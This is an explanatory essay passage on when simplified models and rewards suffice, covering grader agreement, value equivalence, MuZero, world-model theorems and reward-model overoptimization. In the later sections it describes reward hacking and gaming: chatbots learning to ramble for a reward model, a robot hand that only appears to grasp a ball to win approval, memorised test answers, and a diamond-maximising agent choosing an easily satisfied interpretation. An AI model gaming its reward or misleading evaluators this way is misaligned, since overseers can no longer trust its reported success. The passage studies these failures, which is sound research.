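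Automatic graders are good at checking short answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with two human graders on 400 answers. Overall agreement between any two of the three was at least 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two people agreed least, at 0.85, on a set of questions whose reference answers were probably ambiguous.

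Judging how detailed an answer is can be harder than judging whether it is correct. In Ellinger and Groh's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agreed with a human annotator on the correctness of 93% of 96 answers. When it compared the detail in two answers, it matched the final human verdict 73.5% of the time, and the two human annotators had initially agreed on 68% of the pairs. Older scoring methods can fail to distinguish correct but less detailed answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues tested BLEURT, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, by comparing answers with the most detailed reference. Exact answers scored 0.83 on average, correct but less detailed ones 0.28 and wrong ones 0.26.

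A list of acceptable coarser answers works for dates because each one follows from the full answer. Anyone born on 4 August 1961 was born in 1961. The claim that electrons orbit like planets does not follow from quantum mechanics at any level of detail, so a grader needs another way to decide whether it is good enough. The same is true of Austin's example, "France is hexagonal."

In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual accuracy, annotators do not count an answer as a hallucination if it is right overall but partly inaccurate, though they do record the inaccurate part. Under a rule adapted from this one, an answer to "What holds an atom together?" could mention orbits and still pass, with the orbits noted as an inaccuracy. An answer to "Do electrons follow definite paths?" that described orbits would fail, because it would get the main point wrong.

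The grader would also have to account for who is asking. Kalai and colleagues observe that a small mistake in study help usually does less harm than overstating a lift's capacity on its sign, but a misconception does more harm if the student's next course builds on it. For a chemistry student, a grader could require a brief warning that electrons don't really follow orbits. For a young child, it could accept the planetary picture without one. These choices matter even more if developers train a model on the grader's scores. Rejecting every simplification would train the model to overload a child's answer with qualifications, while accepting them all would train it to present the planetary picture to a chemistry student as fact.

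## Planning and reward: optimising against a simplified description

When developers train a model on a grader's scores, training favours whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it overrates. A robot that plans with an internal model of its surroundings has a similar problem, because it picks the plan that scores best in that model. The internal model can leave out a lot and still lead to good choices. But searching for the highest score also tends to find plans that the model overrates, so a model that is accurate for typical plans may be inadequate for choosing the best one.

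### What a planner can leave out

A robot might be in a maze with two exits. Exit A is two steps from the start and exit B is four. Reaching either exit earns one point, but each step multiplies the point's value by 0.9, so A is worth 0.81 and B about 0.66. Each morning, the wallpaper at the start is randomly red or green. A model that always predicts green is wrong about the wallpaper half the time, but it gives the right values for both exits, so a robot that plans with it will correctly choose A.

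Now suppose exit A is locked on mornings when the wallpaper is red, and the robot can't turn back once it has set off. A model without the wallpaper can at best treat A as open half the time, which makes A worth about 0.4, so the robot walks to B every day and earns 0.66. If its model included the wallpaper, the robot would go to A on green mornings and B on red ones, and would earn 0.73 on average.

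Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot or program that acts) learns from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect from there by following it, with later rewards counting for less. Two models are value equivalent if they agree, in every state, on the average of

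r + γ × v(s′),

where r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and γ is the discount for delay (0.9 in the maze). They have to agree for every policy in a chosen set and every function v in another chosen set. The two sets describe what the model is for, and models that differ only in other ways are equally good.

Larger sets of policies and functions leave fewer acceptable models. In a maze with 10 squares and 4 possible moves, a complete model contains 400 probabilities, one for each combination of square, move and next square. If the policies cover all four moves, each independent function v imposes 40 conditions on those probabilities. Ten such functions determine all 400, leaving only the true model.

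A planner doesn't need every function, though, only those that are the values of real policies. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, showed that if models have to match only these long-run values, several can remain acceptable even when the set contains every policy. Planning perfectly with any of them still gives the best policy in the real environment. If the values of the chosen policies don't depend on some feature, such as the background of an image, a model can predict anything at all about it. (The policies matter here. To evaluate a robot that picked its exit by the colour of the wallpaper, even for no good reason, we would need a model that included the colour.)

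In tests on small games, Grimm and colleagues limited how much their models could represent. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better play than models trained to predict the next state, especially under the tightest limits. A small model trained to predict everything uses some of its capacity on details that don't matter for choosing actions.

#### MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), is a well-known example of this approach. MuZero converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and predicts how those numbers would change after each possible move. From each hidden state, it predicts the immediate reward, the value of the position and the move to play. The loss function scores only these three predictions,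 so the hidden state does not have to resemble a board.

MuZero was not given the rules of the games it played. It still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games. In Go, searching with its model for 10 seconds per move worked as well as searching with a perfect model, although MuZero had learned from searches of about a tenth of a second.

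*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that MuZero's loss can favour a wrong model over a correct one if the model makes random predictions. As with the blurred rain forecasts, squared error favours an average over a realistic guess. If a move leads with equal probability to a position worth 0 or one worth 10, a model that always predicts an imaginary position worth 5 gets a lower loss than a correct model that predicts each half the time. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several predictions from the model and subtracting the part of the loss that comes from their spread. MuZero itself avoids the problem because its model makes a single prediction for each move.

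### What a capable agent has to know

A planner can ignore much about the world, but an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have some model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models*. For such agents, the proof rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

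Their theorem concerns goals made of several steps, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the largest number of steps in any of its sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Then anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate P with an error of at most

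√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The calculation uses the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of attempts, and an agent will try it 100 times. It can aim for the door to open exactly 20 times or exactly 21 times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. An ideal agent picks 21, because that is more likely. It also prefers 30 to 29, but not 31 to 30. The point where its preference switches shows that the door opens about 30% of the time, even if the agent has never stated a probability.

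The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must have at least two actions, see the whole state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Real agents rarely see everything, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. They also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, which the agent might not use to plan.

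The theorem's guarantee has an important gap for rare events. With a depth of 500 and a failure rate of 10%, the formula allows an error of about 0.2 percentage points for an event with a probability of 0.1%, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities. For example, a robot that only has to pick the better of two doors can be right every time without knowing how often either opens.

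They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents' models. But the agents did well on average, and as they learned to achieve deeper goals, the error in the recovered probabilities still shrank.

#### Accurate in some places

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions using only the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. This limits how widely the theorem applies, but doesn't contradict it, because the theorem sets a maximum depth.

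Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, such as picking up a key. They use goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent's failure rate on them is at most δ, the error in P is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + P(1 − P) × δ/(1 − 2δ).

The table gives both limits, in percentage points, for a transition with a probability of 50%:

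| Depth of goals | Richens and colleagues, δ = 10% | Lu and colleagues, δ = 10% | Richens and colleagues, δ = 1% | Lu and colleagues, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The newer limit is much tighter for a reliable agent. For a less reliable one it is looser at great depth, because its second term does not shrink as n grows. (Richens and colleagues also show that for nearly perfect agents and very deep goals, the error falls faster than their general formula suggests.)

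A drawback of Lu and colleagues' method is that an inspector must already know a transition's true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or records, to certify it. Lu and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour alone is not enough where the agent performs badly, since someone could invent a false world in which the same behaviour looks competent.

They tried the method on a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent's knowledge had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at places where its knowledge had failed, the agent wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops.

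#### Narrow and broad tasks

Both lines of research show that fewer models are good enough when more is required of them. Grimm and colleagues start with many acceptable models and rule some out as the model has to serve more policies and functions. Richens and colleagues start with an agent that has passed a demanding set of tests and show that hardly any inaccurate models could be left. A robot that only has to leave the maze can ignore the wallpaper, but if its goals include different numbers of red mornings, its choices will reveal how often the wallpaper is red. Like the robot that only has to leave the maze, the orbit networks had one narrow task, so ellipses were enough.

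A developer who wants to know how much an agent's model must capture should therefore start by listing the goals the agent will have to achieve. A general-purpose agent needs a model that captures a great deal, because it has to achieve many different goals.

### Why searching makes errors matter more

A model might be accurate for all but one plan in 10,000, and hugely overrate that one. Someone who tests it on 100 random plans has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. A planner that uses it to compare 10,000 random plans has a 63% chance of including at least one overrated plan, and if it does, it will choose one. With 100,000 plans, it is almost certain to choose an overrated one.

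*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found this weakness in the models MuZero learned for three simple games: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards well for the moves MuZero usually made and worse for moves it rarely made. When the program searched freely, without the network that normally suggests promising moves, it succeeded to some extent with the pole but failed completely in the other two games.

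The suggestions therefore save time and also keep the search among familiar moves, where the model is accurate. A model that is adequate for this guided search can be useless for an unguided one, much like Parker's forecasting models, whose adequacy also depends on the procedure around them. But a model that is wrong about unfamiliar moves can't help MuZero find much better ones.

#### Robots that exploit the simulator

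Simulated creatures can evolve to exploit errors in a simulator's physics as a source of free energy. In the 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures by repeatedly selecting the fastest and varying their designs. Some reached unrealistically high speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. Joel Lehman and colleagues include this case in a 2020 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution. The collection also describes creatures that evolved to jump by knocking two of their own body parts together, which set off a bug that threw them into the air.

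The twitching creatures exploited the way the simulator handled time. It moved forward in small steps and treated speeds and forces as constant during each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (2πf × Δt)²,

where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the length of a step. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a spring that bounces once a second gains 4% more energy each second, which a designer might never notice. One that bounces ten times a second gains about fifty times its energy. The simulator was good enough for ordinary swimming, but selecting for speed pushed the creatures out of its regime of validity.

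Shorter time steps would reduce this error, but evolution could then favour faster twitches. A better safeguard is to reject any creature that gains more energy than its muscles supply, which real physics rules out. This would catch many errors that nobody had anticipated, but not errors that conserve energy.

### Chatbots and reward models

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the chatbot will learn to ramble. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

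Some disappointment is inevitable even if the reward model's errors are purely random. Let the score be the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true gain is then the apparent gain multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

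If the scoring errors have the same variance as the answers' true quality, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers appears to be about 4.6 standard deviations better than average but is actually about 2.3 better. That is still a large improvement, and choosing from more answers would increase it. Random errors of this kind waste effort but don't make the chatbot worse. It gets worse only if the errors grow as its answers become less like those in the comparisons.

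#### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this effect without paying for many human judgements, so they replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion adjustable numbers. They called it the gold model and defined its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion adjustable numbers, on those labels.

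The researchers then optimised a chatbot against each proxy using either best-of-n, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one, or reinforcement learning, in which training changes the chatbot itself. They measured how far the chatbot's answers had moved from the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called the square root of this divergence d. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000.

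The proxy's scores kept rising as d grew, while the gold model's scores typically rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation raises this score at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors later lower it. The researchers chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

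Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with n, if the peak came at 1,000 answers, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion answers. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, but d is not limited in the same way, because further training can keep moving the chatbot away from where it started.

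Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the settings.

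These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now old and small, and the gold model only approximated human judgement. But the effect also appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem in them and may have made it worse.

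#### Do better rewards solve the problem?

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the true gain in a simplified setting where the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Whichever of the two quantities in the braces is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to justify moving the chatbot any further.

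If p is 1 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. A company would need about a trillion comparisons to double the 3.8 limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and let them choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The best gold score each proxy achieved grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M itself fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Formulas proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse in every test.

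The limit applies to comparisons chosen in advance. A company can instead collect new comparisons of the chatbot's answers as they change, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that k rounds of this would add β × d × log k to the gain. At the distance where a single reward model gives its best result, four rounds would multiply the gain by about 2.4. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

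For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as running a program on test cases or verifying a proof. Such a check has no learned preference for long answers, but it can still differ from the goal. A program that has merely stored the answers to 20 tests will pass all 20. Proof checkers are much harder to exploit because a sound one accepts only valid proofs, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Checkable rewards therefore help most when the check covers nearly everything people care about, which it seldom does for essays or medical advice.

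Asking people directly can also fail. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn from human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned only to appear to grasp the ball, which was enough to win approval. A model that predicted those judgements perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour.

### An agent told to make diamond

A goal can also become inadequate because the agent's description of the world improves. In a thought experiment associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, programmers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. Its model of physics treats atoms as basic objects, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent then learns better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. Its predictions improve, but its goal still refers to carbon atoms, which are not basic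 objects in the new model.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. (An ontology, in this sense, is the list of things and states that a model contains.) de Blanc argues that such an agent needs a well-defined procedure for resolving the crisis, because it can't make plans towards its goal until it knows what the goal means in the new model. MuZero would not face this crisis, since its rewards come from the game and not from objects in its hidden state.

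The most natural approach is for the agent to search its new model for patterns that behave as carbon atoms did in the old one. It would find clusters with six protons that form up to four bonds. Chemists did much the same when physicists discovered the nucleus, and nearly all of chemistry still held. But the old definition doesn't cover distinctions that the old model lacked. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but some have eight, and half of those turn into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The old definition doesn't determine whether a crystal made of these heavier nuclei counts as diamond. Bonds also become a matter of degree in quantum mechanics, because electrons spread out between atoms. An agent maximising the count will look for the arrangement that takes the fewest resources and just qualifies as bonded, whether or not people would recognise the result as diamond.

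The programmers could have the agent predict with the new physics and then convert each prediction back into atoms to count the diamond. This preserves the original goal wherever the atomic picture works. Deep inside a star, where heat strips electrons from nuclei, there are no ordinary bonds to count, and the conversion may give meaningless counts. If some of those counts are large, an agent that maximises the count has a reason to seek out such conditions.

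The programmers could avoid having to define diamond by training a network on examples of real diamonds and things that resemble them, then rewarding the agent for whatever the network classifies as diamond. But that network is a reward model, with the weaknesses described above, and it might be easier for the agent to make objects that the network misclassifies as diamond than to make diamond.

Alternatively, the agent could ask people whenever its goal becomes unclear. They could quickly settle the question about heavy carbon. This works less well if the new physics is too strange for people to understand the question, or if the agent doesn't detect that its goal has become ambiguous. The agent also needs a reason to ask, and one that optimises only the old count may instead choose an interpretation that is easier to satisfy.

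All these answers would work better if the programmers asked for less. To make a single stone for a ring, the agent can use ordinary carbon under ordinary conditions, where every reasonable translation of "diamond" gives the same result. If the programmers ask for as much diamond as possible, the agent has a reason to look for cases where the translations give different results.
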